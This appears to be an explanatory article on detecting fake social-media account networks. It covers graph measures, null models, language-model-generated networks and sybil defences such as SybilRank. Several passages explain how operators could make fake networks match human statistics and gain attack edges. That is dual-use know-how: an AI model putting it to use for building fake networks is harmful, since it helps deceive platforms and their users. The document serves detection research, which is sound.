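# Detecting fake account networks whose connections are generated to look real

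## Fake account networks and the graph they leave

A fake account network is a group of social media accounts that one person or organisation operates while passing them off as separate users. Operators build these networks to make a cause look popular, sell likes and followers, run scams or shout down critics. Platforms and researchers look for them in what the accounts post and in the *social graph*, where each account is a point (a node) and each follow, reply or other interaction is a line between two points (an edge). *Bot detection by friends graph in social networks* (Kolomeets, Chechulin and Kotenko, 2021) argues that a fake account can imitate a profile more easily than the structure of a person's friendships. That argument is weaker now than in 2021 because generative network models, which produce artificial graphs with chosen or learned properties, now match human networks on several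 of the usual measures.

Operators care about how their accounts are connected as well as what they post, because attention mostly travels along existing links. *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (Failla, Mesina and Rossetti, 2026) examined 173 million likes, reposts, replies and quotes from 2023 on Bluesky, a microblogging platform whose default feed shows posts from followed accounts in date order. In 74.5% of these interactions, the user already followed either the post's author or someone who had passed the post on. Accounts with no place in other people's networks also struggle to gain one. Users who first engaged with an author two steps away in the follow graph followed that author within thirty days 11.9% of the time, compared with 3.3% for authors further away.

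### Bots, sybils and coordinated inauthentic behaviour

A *bot* is an account that software runs, whether or not it deceives anyone. An account that posts earthquake alerts under an honest name is a bot, and *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018), a typology for researchers and policymakers, lists harmless commercial uses alongside spam. People also run fake accounts by hand. *It is not all automated and false* (2026), a study of attempts to suppress the #MahsaAmini movement on Persian-language Twitter, describes "cyborgs", accounts that a person and a program operate together, and hypothesizes that ordinary citizens and politicians can also take part in suppression. It therefore proposes measuring the probability that an account belongs to an inauthentic coordinated campaign, instead of the usual probability that it is a bot.

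A *sybil* is one of many fake accounts under a single operator's control, whether software or a person does the posting. The term comes from computer security. Designers of peer-to-peer systems guard against a faulty member by relying on several members at once, but one machine posing as many defeats this safeguard. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that such an attack is always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under assumptions too extreme to hold in practice. A social media company could act as that authority, but if it lets people sign up without proof of identity, it has to look for sybils afterward.

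Accounts used by commercial sellers don't always fit these categories. Kolomeets and colleagues bought likes on VKontakte, a Russian social network, from three companies that trade in bots. They judged from the sellers' descriptions that software ran the low-quality accounts, while the high-quality ones probably had human operators or belonged to users of an exchange platform. Someone who clicks for a reward from a genuine personal account is neither a bot nor a sybil, but a detector trained on purchased likes will be trained on that person's activity too.

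*Coordinated inauthentic behaviour* means accounts working together while misleading others about who runs them. Facebook introduced the phrase in July 2018 and has repeatedly changed its definition, according to *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 studies. The 2018 definition covered any group of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they were or what they were doing. A year later, fake accounts had to be central to the operation. Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy requires false identities to be central and operators to use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. An intermediate version also required operators to mainly seek to manipulate public debate, but Meta has since removed that condition. Lists of accounts that Meta removed under this label in different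 years may therefore contain different kinds of accounts, which matters to anyone who trains or tests a detector on them.

Real users also coordinate. In June 2020 teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then cancel, leaving many seats empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not mislead its users.

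Automation is also a poor indicator of coordination. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) compared the two among Twitter communities and found almost no correlation, though one community had higher automation scores throughout. On that evidence, a bot detector would often be the wrong tool for finding coordinated campaigns. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) also used tweets about that election in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*. They label accounts only as coordinated, because the tweets do not establish whether the accounts are authentic.

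### How activity becomes a graph

The simplest graph is made of follows, with an arrow from each follower to the account it follows. For *A Blue Start*, Smith, Amburg and colleagues (2025) collected nearly all the follows on Bluesky up to October 2025, a total of 2.42 billion among 36.4 million accounts.

The direction of a follow matters because an operator decides whom its accounts follow, and can have them all follow one another, but a stranger decides whether to follow back. Follows from genuine accounts are therefore harder to get than follows to them, so an analyst examining attack edges (the links between fake and real accounts) has to check the direction of each one. A lack of followers is weak evidence on its own, though. On Bluesky, 13.6 million accounts, more than a third of the graph, have no followers, while only 2.1 million follow nobody.

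A graph of replies takes a little more work to build. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) maps Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its graph has an arrow from each commenter to each account whose post or comment they answered, weighted by the number of such replies.

Shares are worse because the raw record is misleading. Di Marco and colleagues explain that when one user reposts a message and a second user reposts it from the first, Twitter's data link both directly to the original author, so a chain of reposts looks like a star with the author in the middle. They rebuild the chain by assuming that each user reposted from the most recent reposter whom that user follows. This is a sensible guess, but it makes the share graph depend on the follow graph, so errors in the follow graph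 carry into the share graph.

Some links join accounts that have never interacted. For example, an analyst can build a graph from subscriptions by linking every pair of accounts that subscribe to the same channel, so a channel with 1,000 subscribers produces 499,500 links. Kolomeets and colleagues warn that such indirect connections give distorted information, although on messaging services, where friend lists are private, there may be nothing else to analyse.

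Many standard measures also require a graph whose links have no direction. Hou and Ji use the common rule, which keeps a link between two accounts if either one replied to the other. Applied to follows, this rule treats a one-sided follow the same as a mutual one, so a fake account that followed a thousand strangers would have a thousand ties even if none followed it back. To interpret a clustering or path-length figure, readers therefore need to know whether the analyst removed link direction first.

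### The measures

**Degree** is the number of links an account has. In a follow graph, in-degree counts an account's followers and out-degree counts the accounts it follows. Every follow adds one to the total of each, so their averages are equal. On Bluesky, both averages are 66.3, but the largest in-degree is 28,062,787 and the largest out-degree is 844,408. A distribution like this, with many small values and a few very large ones, is *long-tailed*. Researchers often describe it with a power law, in which the share of accounts with degree *k* is proportional to *k* raised to the power −γ. If γ is 2, accounts with ten times as many links are a hundred times rarer.

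An account's **clustering coefficient** is the share of possible links among its neighbours that exist. Four neighbours can have 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 links among them, so if three exist, the coefficient is 3/6, or 0.5. For *k* neighbours with *E* links among them, the coefficient is 2*E* / (*k*(*k* − 1)).

Two methods give a single clustering figure for a whole network, and their results can differ widely. One averages the clustering coefficients of all the accounts. The other counts the triangles in the graph, multiplies by three and divides by the number of connected triples (an account together with any two of its neighbours). If a celebrity is linked to 100 fans, who are linked to one another only in 50 separate pairs, each fan scores 1 because its two neighbours, the celebrity and the other fan in the pair, are linked. The celebrity scores about 0.01, because only 50 of the 4,950 possible pairs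 of fans are linked. The average over all 101 accounts is 0.99, while the triangle method gives 0.03.

The same happens with real data. For one reply network, *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports 0.470 by the first method and 0.043 by the second. Hou and Ji give the formula for the second method but call it the "average clustering coefficient". It is therefore risky to compare clustering figures from two studies without first comparing their formulas.

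Either figure also needs a baseline. In a random network with the same number of accounts and links, the expected clustering coefficient is the average degree divided by the number of accounts, or a few in a million for a platform of Bluesky's size. *The Rise of Bluesky* (Seckin, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports a real value orders of magnitude higher. Friends of friends tend to be friends, and chance alone would almost never produce that much clustering.

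**Path length** is the number of links on the shortest route between two accounts, usually averaged over all pairs that have a route between them. Holtz found an average of 2.91 in Moltbook's reply network, slightly below Facebook's in the early 2010s. Short paths are easy to produce, since a few heavily connected accounts can bring everyone within three or four steps of each other. The combination of short paths and high clustering is called a "small world", and Holtz cautions that it appears in many systems that are not meaningfully social.

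A **community** is a set of accounts with more links among themselves than to the rest of the network. Algorithms divide a graph into communities and score the division by its *modularity*, which is the share of links that fall inside communities minus the share expected if each account kept its degree but linked at random. A modularity near zero means the division is no better than chance. In a sample of Bluesky's follower network, Seckin and colleagues found three broad communities, which they attributed partly to language (Japanese, Portuguese and English).

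**Reciprocity** is the share of arrows that have a counterpart pointing back. If one account follows three others and one of them follows back, two of the four arrows have a counterpart, so reciprocity is 0.5, even though only one pair in three is mutual. Moltbook's figure of 0.197 looks low beside the 30–70% that Holtz cites for some human networks, and the link counts behind it imply that only about 11% of linked pairs replied in both directions. However, the data cover just three and a half days, which gave slow repliers little time. Reciprocity is also the measure that makes the best use of link direction, because an operator can raise it freely inside its own network but has to persuade strangers to link back to raise it anywhere else.

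### What "organic" can mean

Calling a network organic can mean that its measurements resemble those of human networks on average, that it resembles the particular community it claims to be, or that it consists of real people acting as themselves. A network can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others, and much of the confusion about detectors comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

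Fake networks can most easily imitate the general structure of human networks. Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, compared eight real friendship networks, among physicians, students and prisoners for example, with networks that language models generated for 50 fictional Americans. The best model matched the real networks on density (the share of possible links that exist), clustering, connectivity and degree distribution. But all six models overestimated political *homophily*, the tendency of similar people to befriend each other, and generated far fewer cross-party friendships than real networks have. The researchers measured this by dividing the observed share of links that cross a group line by the share that random mixing would give, so a value of 0.5 would mean half as many cross-party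 friendships as chance predicts. The networks were small and came from models that are now old, and newer models may well have lost this bias. Still, a checker who knew how often Americans befriend people of another party would have spotted these networks as fake, even though they would have passed a check of clustering and degree alone.

AI agents run the accounts on Moltbook, yet Hou and Ji found the same relationship between its numbers of links and accounts as in human networks, although its internal organisation differs. It is unclear whether the platform contains "real people". Holtz describes it as a platform of AI agents only, while Hou and Ji call it a hybrid because people design the agents and set their objectives. Moltbook's low reciprocity is weak evidence about what a network built to deceive would look like, because nobody built Moltbook to pass for a human community.

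Meta's rules depend on the third sense, who is behind the accounts and whether they lie about it. Graph measures are least useful for judging this. Real people can be inauthentic, like the paid clickers on VKontakte. They can also have good reason to hide their identities. Mannocci and colleagues give the example of Arab Spring participants who did so to avoid government surveillance, and class their coordination as inauthentic and harmless.

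Real people acting as themselves can also leave a graph that looks like a fake network's. Bluesky users can publish a "starter pack", a list of typically 8 to 150 accounts with a button that follows all of them at once, and Smith and colleagues counted 365,842 of these. Everyone who presses the same button follows the same block of accounts, as members of a crude sybil network would. Timing can also mislead. After Brazil blocked X on 30 August 2024, nearly half a million accounts quickly appeared on Bluesky, most of them writing in Portuguese, and Seckin and colleagues think that most of these users went back once X returned in October. Disposable fake accounts would also be expected to register in large numbers and then go silent, but these were very probably Brazilians who wanted somewhere to post.

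## Choosing what an ordinary network should look like

An investigator who calls a group of accounts abnormal needs a model of a normal one. Network scientists use a *null model*, a randomly generated graph that keeps some features of the real network, such as how many followers each account has, and leaves the rest to chance. A group can then look suspicious only in the features left to chance, so the choice of null model strongly affects whether the group is judged abnormal.

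### Random graphs and graphs that keep degrees

The *random graph*, which the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied in 1959, links every pair of accounts with the same probability. It reproduces the short paths of human networks but has almost no clustering and no real communities. It also has no celebrity accounts, because nearly every account has close to the average number of links, and *Community detection in graphs* (2009) calls it a poor description of real networks for this reason. If the random graph is used as the baseline, almost any circle of friends looks abnormal.

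The *configuration model* keeps each account's number of links, or degree, but randomises which accounts they connect to. *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences* (2021) describes one way to build it, which is to repeatedly pick two links and swap their ends, so that A–B and C–D become A–D and C–B. The *Chung-Lu model* matches the given degrees only on average, according to *Random Graphs with Prescribed K-Core Sequences* (2021).

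Both models reproduce the long tail of popular accounts but lose most clustering and community structure. Comparing a real network with them therefore shows which of its features degrees can explain. When Hou and Ji rewired the reply network of Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, the share of accounts in its largest connected part barely changed, so degrees account for that share. The rewired copies had much less clustering than the real network, so degrees alone don't explain its clustering. The same comparison works for accounts that share the same web links, using a null model that keeps how much each account shares and how popular each link is.

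Configuration models come in several versions, and *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (2016) shows that choosing the wrong one can change a study's conclusion. The versions differ, for example, in whether an account may link to itself or link to another account more than once. A follow graph needs the version that forbids both, since nobody can follow themselves or follow the same account twice, while a graph of individual replies has to allow repeated links.

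### Two hundred accounts that follow each other

Suppose an investigator is examining a group of 200 accounts in a network with 100 million follows. Together, the accounts make 2,000 follows and receive 3,000. *Community structure in directed networks* (Leicht and Newman, 2007) adapts the configuration model to directed links. In this model, the expected number of follows from one account to another is the number the first makes times the number the second receives, divided by all the follows in the network. Added up over the whole group, this gives 2,000 × 3,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.06 expected follows inside the group, but the investigator counts 800.

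The random graph gives a similar figure, about 0.04, because these accounts are roughly as active as the average. The two models differ for famous accounts. For 200 celebrities who make 20,000 follows and receive 20 million in total, the configuration model predicts 4,000 follows among themselves. The random graph still predicts 0.04, so an investigator who relied on it would flag the celebrities for being popular.

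The 200 accounts have 800 follows among them, against an expected 0.06. That rules out coincidence, but it shows only that the accounts are not strangers. A football club with 200 members would produce the same figures if each member followed four others on average, which is just 2% of the follows possible among them.

If an algorithm picked out a group for being dense, the group's density is no further evidence. Algorithms that maximise modularity find communities in almost any network. In *Emergence of network communities driven by local rules* (2025), one such method reported at least two communities in every network of ten or more accounts, including networks whose links had been shuffled. *Community detection algorithms* (2009) warns that random graphs can contain "pseudocommunities", although one method it tested, Infomap, usually put all the accounts of a random graph into a single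 group. Anyone who relies on a community-finding algorithm should therefore run it on shuffled copies of the network first.

### A fairer comparison with a block model

The *stochastic block model* sorts accounts into groups and gives each pair of groups its own probability of a link, typically high within a group and low between groups. This reproduces communities, which the configuration model cannot do. But the plain version, like the random graph, gives all members of a group similar degrees, so it tends to split real communities in the wrong place. *Model Selection for Degree-corrected Block Models* (2012) gives the example of American political blogs, where the model divides both liberals and conservatives into popular "leaders" and obscure "followers". *Stochastic blockmodels and community structure in networks* (Karrer and Newman, 2010) corrects this by letting accounts in the same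 group have different degrees.

*Community detection in networks* (2016) explains that, in the corrected model, the figure for each pair of groups measures how common links are relative to the configuration model. Suppose the 200 accounts all belong to a community of 20,000 football fans in one city, who make 200,000 follows and receive 250,000. The configuration model expects 200,000 × 250,000 / 100,000,000 = 500 follows within this community. If there are actually 150,000, that is 300 times as many. The block model applies that factor to everyone in the community, so it expects 0.06 × 300 = 18 follows among the 200 accounts. The observed 800 is 44 times this number, compared with 13,000 times the number expected under the configuration model.

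A genuine club would still stand out, because its members know one another better than the city's fans do in general. The investigator can fit a finer model that puts each club, choir and school year in its own group, then compare the suspicious group with these. If confirmed clubs of similar size and activity have 5,000 to 20,000 times as many follows between members as the configuration model predicts, a group with 13,000 times as many is ordinary. These figures are invented, and a real investigation would have to measure them on groups known to be genuine.

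Whether a block model makes a set of accounts look abnormal depends on how many groups it uses, and better fitting does not remove this weakness. Every club looks abnormal if the model has only a few large groups, but with enough small ones, the 200 accounts get their own group, the model predicts exactly 800 follows, and nothing looks abnormal. A sybil network fits into its own group just as well as a club does. The model can measure how tightly knit the accounts are relative to others, but the investigator has to decide which accounts to compare them with.

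### Generators that aim for realism

Some generators start from a theory of how networks grow. In *preferential attachment*, accounts join one at a time and are more likely to link to accounts that already have many links. This produces a long tail of highly connected accounts without anyone specifying it, but Chang and colleagues point out that the model misses community structure and clustering. The *small-world model* starts with accounts in a ring, each linked to its nearest neighbours, and redirects a few links at random. This produces high clustering and short paths, but an unrealistic distribution of links per account.

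*Kronecker graphs* begin with a small table of link probabilities, perhaps two by two. Repeatedly multiplying the table by itself enlarges it until it has a row and a column for every account. A pattern in the small table, such as a dense core and a sparse periphery, then repeats at every scale. The method can produce very large graphs with popular hubs, but it draws each link independently, so it produces too few triangles.

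The same limit applies to every generator that draws links independently, including the random graph, Chung-Lu, block models, Kronecker graphs and several neural networks. Chanpuriya, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2021) proved this in *On the Power of Edge Independent Graph Models*. Their proof uses a model's *overlap*, the share of links that two graphs drawn from it have in common on average. An overlap of 1 means the model produces the same graph every time.

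The reasoning is short. If *P*(A,B) is the probability of a link between A and B, then the chance of a triangle among A, B and C is *P*(A,B) × *P*(B,C) × *P*(C,A). The expected number of triangles is the sum of this product over all trios. It can be large only if many of the individual probabilities are large, and in that case the same links turn up in every draw, so the overlap is high. The exact result is

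expected triangles ≤ (√2 / 3) × (overlap × expected links)^(3/2)

For a network of 1 million accounts and 10 million links, and a model whose graphs share one link in 10,000, the bound allows about 15,000 triangles. If 10% of the network's connected triples closed into triangles, which is not unusual for friendships, it would have more than 6 million. Chanpuriya and colleagues also cite tests on a citation network with 2,802 triangles, where no model in this class averaged more than 1,461.

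A baseline from this class will make genuine friends look too closely connected, for the same reason the configuration model does. A shortage of triangles helps detect only simple generators, because the proof does not cover those whose links depend on one another. *On the Role of Edge Dependency in Graph Generative Models* (2023) sorts generators by this dependence into three nested levels, from those that draw every link independently to those in which any link may depend on any other.

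GraphRNN, one of the more flexible generators, is a neural network that builds a graph one node at a time. It chooses each new node's links based on the links already in the graph, so it can learn that friends of friends tend to become friends. *Graph diffusion models* train on graphs that have been gradually scrambled by adding and deleting links, and learn to reverse the scrambling. They then generate a new graph by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Both can reproduce the degrees, clustering and communities of their training graphs. However, as Chang and colleagues note, deep learning generators typically need many example networks from the relevant domain and adapt poorly to others. A model trained on school friendships would give a bad baseline for follows on Bluesky.

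### Networks formed by language-model agents

Language models can generate a network without any example graphs if researchers describe a set of fictional people and ask the model whom each would befriend. Chang and colleagues compared such networks with real friendship networks, and did the same for networks from classical models that they had tuned to fit the real ones. They used a distance that is 0 when two distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The best language-model networks had an average distance of 0.330 from the real ones, compared with 0.499 for the best classical model, the small-world model.

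These networks were much more politically sorted than real ones. Even the most realistic set had 66% fewer cross-party friendships than chance predicts, compared with 47% fewer on Twitter. The networks also varied less than real ones, perhaps partly because they all used the same fictional people, while the real ones came from very different communities. Still, several supposedly unrelated groups with nearly identical measurements would deserve a closer look, even if each looked normal by itself.

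In *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026) tested how stable such biases are by generating 192 networks with three sizes of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Politics was the strongest influence on friendship under three of the four ways of posing the task, while age was usually the strongest under the fourth. Writing the prompt in Hindi sharply changed the tendency to befriend people of the same religion but hardly changed political sorting. Networks from the two larger models differed on 9–10% of possible links, while those from the smallest differed from either on 19–24%. Excess political sorting is therefore the most dependable sign of a generated network, but a detector built around one model's patterns could easily fail on another's.

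Even political sorting may depend on how researchers ask. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) placed 50 agents in a simulated world where they could post, send messages and join groups, with no task and no list of people to choose from. In ten runs from the same starting point, agents showed no preference for others from their own region and only a weak one for similar personalities. They suggest that a model given a list of people with labelled attributes chooses by those attributes, while agents who meet in conversation respond to what the other expresses. Their results concern region and personality, not party, so they don't show that the political bias disappears.

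Some measures in that simulation resemble those of human networks. Modularity was 0.43, which is typical of human social networks, and 82% of the links in private messages ran in both directions. Alisch and colleagues also compared the agents' contacts with recorded face-to-face contacts among people at a conference. Several contact measures matched, but lasting ties did not. In every run the agents contacted one another widely at first, then settled into a few persistent pairs. Pairs that recurred in at least five of the ten runs were 2.7 times as common as expected by chance, even after allowing for each agent's sociability. That result held only for the main combination of model and personalities, and other combinations produced noticeably different networks.

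Networks measured on live platforms look less human. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 40 days of activity on Moltbook and found 1.15 million directed links between agents, only 3.3% of which were reciprocated. This is no higher than the 19.7% Holtz found in the site's first days, which suggests that slow replies don't explain Holtz's low figure. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their result with 30–60% in human online communities and 22% on Twitter. The first comparison is better because the Twitter figure counts follows rather than comments.

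Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, compared six months of Moltbook with Reddit in the first half of 2008, soon after Reddit let users create their own communities. They counted the patterns that comments form among three accounts. Moltbook had more cases of one account commenting on two others that neither replied nor interacted with each other. Reddit had more chains and more mutual exchanges.

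They also found that Reddit communities that shared many users covered similar topics, with an average similarity of 0.61 compared with 0.34 for random groupings. On Moltbook, the figures were 0.43 and 0.35. An investigator could similarly check whether accounts that are close in a suspicious group's graph write about similar topics. Di Ciocco and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit in 2008 and Moltbook in 2026 differ in many ways besides who uses them, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other sites.

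Other measures differ in how well they separate agents from people. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) studied follows on Chirper.ai, a site similar to X where AI agents run all the accounts. It found a long-tailed degree distribution like those of human networks, so degree alone would not have distinguished these agents from people. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) studied Moltbook's group discussions and found that a few hub accounts attracted comments from others who did not interact with each other. Moltbook's groups scored 0.41 for internal structure, compared with 0.69 for human face-to-face groups. Face-to-face groups are a demanding baseline, since many human comment sections would probably also score lower.

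One-sided conversation is not a reliable sign of an AI account, because it may reflect Moltbook's instructions more than how AI agents behave in general. Moltbook's agents fetch an instruction file from the site every 30 minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the agents' behaviour changed quickly when the site changed explicit steps or limits in that file, but that they mostly ignored general encouragement, such as advice to upvote good posts. Alisch and colleagues' simulation, which produced many two-way messages, also supports this explanation. It is also unclear how much the agents decide for themselves. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that public posts cannot show how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its own decisions and how much from a user's direct prompting.

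### Why matching averages does not make a group real

Very different graphs can share the same summary statistics. *Same Stats, Different Graphs* (2018) shows four different graphs that each have 12 nodes, 21 links, 10 triangles and a clustering coefficient of 0.5. In larger networks, vastly more graphs can share the same statistics.

Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, tested what this means for individuals. They used five open-weight language models to generate 1,000 friendship networks among 100 respondents to an American election survey. The respondents had reported how many of their friends and family were Democrats or Republicans, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Of the generated networks, 332 fell within the range of 57 real friendship and friendship-like networks on all five measures checked: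 average degree, clustering, path length, modularity and the share of people in the largest connected part.

They then compared pairs of networks from the same model that had almost the same overall level of political sorting. The same person could have quite different friends in the two networks. For some models and parties, the average difference was around one point on the five-point scale, even among networks that passed all five checks. Compared with the survey, some models gave people too many friends from their own party, and others gave nearly everyone too few Republican friends. The survey relies on people's own impressions of their friends, and the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models might match the survey better, but network-wide averages would still not show whether they did.

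The results also allow a rough estimate of how much passing the check should change an investigator's judgment. Each range covers the middle 95% of the real networks on one measure, so at least 75% of the real networks must pass all five. Suppose an investigator thinks a group is equally likely to be real or generated. If generated networks pass 33% of the time, as they did overall in this study, a pass raises the probability that the group is real from 50% to about 70%. But under one of the five ways of posing the task, 80% of the generated networks passed, and at that rate a pass leaves the probability at about 50%. A failure would still be informative if generated networks passed only 33% of the time, which is a reason to run the check.

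A better test compares the accounts with the community they claim to belong to. If 200 accounts present themselves as nurses in Ohio, the investigator can check how many of their contacts live nearby and whether they follow the hospitals where they say they work. But even a perfect match would not show who runs the accounts. If fake accounts exactly copied the links among a real club's members, they would match the club on every measure of internal structure, and the graph could show a difference only in how the accounts connect to everyone else.

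## Tracing trust outward from known real accounts

Even if fake accounts copied a real club's internal links, they would still need links to everyone else. *Sybil defence* methods examine those outside links. They start from accounts that someone has checked and measure how easily paths along links lead from them to every other account. Since real people have to agree to each friendship, these methods assume that only a few links, called attack edges, join the fake accounts to the rest of the network, so paths that start among real accounts seldom reach the fake ones.

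### The first sybil defences

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) is designed to protect peer-to-peer systems, where no company can check identities. A link in its network means that two people know each other well, as colleagues or relatives do, and trust each other not to create fake identities (sybils). Friends exchange a secret key outside the system, by phone for example, and each honest user accepts only a limited number of friends, such as 30. An operator who wants another link to an honest user, called an attack edge, has to gain another person's trust in real life.

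SybilGuard uses a kind of *random walk*, a path that follows a random link from each account to the next. In a network of a million accounts, each walk has about 2,000 steps. One account accepts another if enough of their walks cross, as walks from two real accounts usually do. A fake account's walk can reach the real accounts only over an attack edge, and two walks that take the same link in the same direction stay together from then on. All the walks that reach the real accounts through one attack edge therefore follow a single path. Accounts have to register along their walks, and a single path has only about 2,000 places, so SybilGuard accepts at most about 2,000 fakes per attack edge.

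SybilGuard's limit is weak, and it disappears above about 15,000 attack edges. Its successor, *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, accepts about 10 fakes per attack edge and works with up to about 100,000 attack edges. To outnumber a million real users, an operator would need about 500 attack edges under SybilGuard and nearly 100,000 under SybilLimit.

### SybilRank, step by step

A social media company can see its whole graph, so it doesn't need accounts to vouch for each other. In 2012 Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues published a method for this case, SybilRank, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*. It produces a ranking instead of a verdict, because they expected any automatic verdict to wrongly suspend too many real users. It works as follows:

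1. The company runs a community-finding algorithm and has staff check a few random accounts in each large community. The ones that prove real become *seeds*, and share a fixed amount of "trust" equally.
2. At each step, every account divides all its trust equally among its neighbours and receives their shares in return.
3. The process stops after about log *n* steps, where *n* is the number of accounts. With logarithms to base 2, a network of 11 million accounts needs 24 steps.
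4. The company divides each account's trust by its number of links.
5. It ranks the accounts by the result, and staff inspect samples from the bottom of the list upward.

The process has to stop early, because if it ran indefinitely, each account's trust would depend only on its number of links, wherever the trust had started. Cao and colleagues show this with a toy network of five real accounts and four fakes. After four steps, every real account has more trust per link than any fake, but after more than 50 steps all nine have the same amount.

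Well-connected accounts collect more trust, so the method divides each account's trust by its number of links. Without this step, a fake account with hundreds of fake friends could outrank a real person with ten friends.

### How much trust can leak

Suppose a network has 1,000 real accounts with 20 links each, which makes 20,000 link ends. Trust starts out evenly spread over these accounts, so each link end carries 1/20,000 of it. If 20 of the links are attack edges, which connect real accounts to fake ones, the first step sends 20/20,000, or 0.1%, of the trust to the fake accounts.

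After each step, an account's trust per link is the average of what its neighbours had per link before the step. An average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so no link carries more than 1/20,000 of the trust in any step. Over ten steps, at most 1% of the trust leaks to the fake accounts.

This calculation doesn't use the links among the fake accounts, so the limit would still be 1% even if an operator generated links that perfectly matched human degrees, clustering and communities. When Cao and colleagues increased the links among simulated fakes from 4 per account to 40, SybilRank's rankings improved. EigenTrust, an older method that also passes trust along links but favours well-connected accounts, did worse.

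The leak also limits how many fakes can rank as high as real accounts. A fake with 20 links needs 0.1% of the trust (20/20,000) to match a typical real account, so a leak of 1% is enough for at most ten such fakes. Fakes with a single link need only a twentieth as much, so up to 200 of them could match real accounts. That is ten per attack edge, or one per attack edge per step. Since the number of steps grows with log *n*, the number of highly ranked fakes is at most proportional to *g* log *n*, where *g* is the number of attack edges. Cao and colleagues prove a bound of this form for attack edges placed at random in a well-connected network.

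The company knows only some of the real accounts, so it can't start by spreading trust evenly across all of them. If it has 50 seeds, each starts with 2% of the trust, and each of a seed's 20 links carries 0.1% in the first step. One attack edge to a seed then leaks as much in that step as all 20 attack edges in the example. Companies therefore have good reason to use many seeds, keep them secret and replace them regularly.

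The guarantee weakens quickly as attack edges multiply. Suppose there are 2,000 of them, joining the 1,000 real accounts to 1,000 fakes that also have 20 links each, and trust spreads evenly within each group. At each step, 10% of the real side's trust crosses over and 10% of the fake side's trust comes back. If *x* is the share on the fake side, the next step makes it 0.1 + 0.8*x*. After ten steps the share is

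(1 − 0.8^10) / 2 ≈ 0.45

With only two attack edges per account, the average fake account has about 80% as much trust as the average real one, a gap that ordinary differences between accounts could easily hide.

Trust tracing can fail sooner on less tidy networks. Cao and colleagues attached 5,000 simulated fakes to a sample of 10,000 Facebook accounts. With 1,500 attack edges, fewer than one for every three fakes, a random real account ranked above a random fake only 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

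### The trial at Tuenti

In August 2011, Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on the friendship graph of Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users. Tuenti had 14 staff checking accounts that other users had reported, and only about 5% of the reported accounts were fake. By contrast, all of the 2,000 accounts at the bottom of SybilRank's list were fake. Samples of 100 from each group of 50,000 suggested that nearly all of the lowest 50,000 were fake, and about 90% of the lowest 200,000.

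Cao and colleagues estimated that staff would need about 570 hours to review those 200,000 accounts and find 180,000 fakes, compared with 10,300 hours to find as many through user reports. The 5% rate of fakes among reported accounts is an easy baseline to beat, though, because people also report real users for behaving badly.

These figures measure precision. The trial provides little evidence about recall because Tuenti kept its estimate of the total number of fakes confidential. Above the lowest-ranked 200,000 accounts, the share of fakes dropped to about 50% and then to about 10%, which Cao and colleagues attribute to fakes that had made many real friends. Tuenti also suited the method. It admitted new members only by invitation, so every fake began with a link to its inviter, and many of the fakes were densely linked to one another.

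### Strangers often say yes

The most important assumption is that attack edges are scarce, and two studies from 2011 cast serious doubt on it. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) examined about 660,000 sybils on Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users. Between 70% and 80% of them had no link to any other sybil. The largest connected group contained 63,541 sybils, with 134,941 links to each other and 9.85 million attack edges. The order in which the links appeared suggested that most links between sybils were accidental.

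The group had about 155 attack edges for every fake account. If the guarantee allowed one highly ranked fake per attack edge per step, with 27 steps for a network of Renren's size, it would allow more than 4,000 times as many highly ranked fakes as the group contained, so it would not limit how many of the group's accounts could rank highly.

The Renren sample may exaggerate how rarely sybils befriend each other. Yang and colleagues' detector found about 100,000 of the accounts. It relied partly on low clustering among an account's friends, so it was more likely to miss sybils in tight groups. But Renren had caught the other 560,000 by earlier methods, and the largest group's attack edges are a problem for the theory regardless of the rest of the sample.

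In the other study, Yazan Boshmaf and colleagues at the University of British Columbia ran 102 fake Facebook accounts for eight weeks to measure how often people befriend strangers. People accepted 3,055 of the 8,570 friend requests, or 36%. The rate was 19% among users picked at random and higher among people who already shared a friend with the fake account. Cao and colleagues noted that Facebook's automatic defences caught only 20% of the fakes, nearly all after users had flagged them.

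Sybils on Renren had 26% of their requests accepted, compared with 79% for normal users. At rates like these, an operator needs four or five friend requests to gain an attack edge, and software can send them for almost nothing. The number of requests the platform lets each account send then limits attack edges. In its reply to the experiment, reported by The Register (2011), Facebook pointed to this kind of rate limiting, along with classifiers for fake accounts and friend requests.

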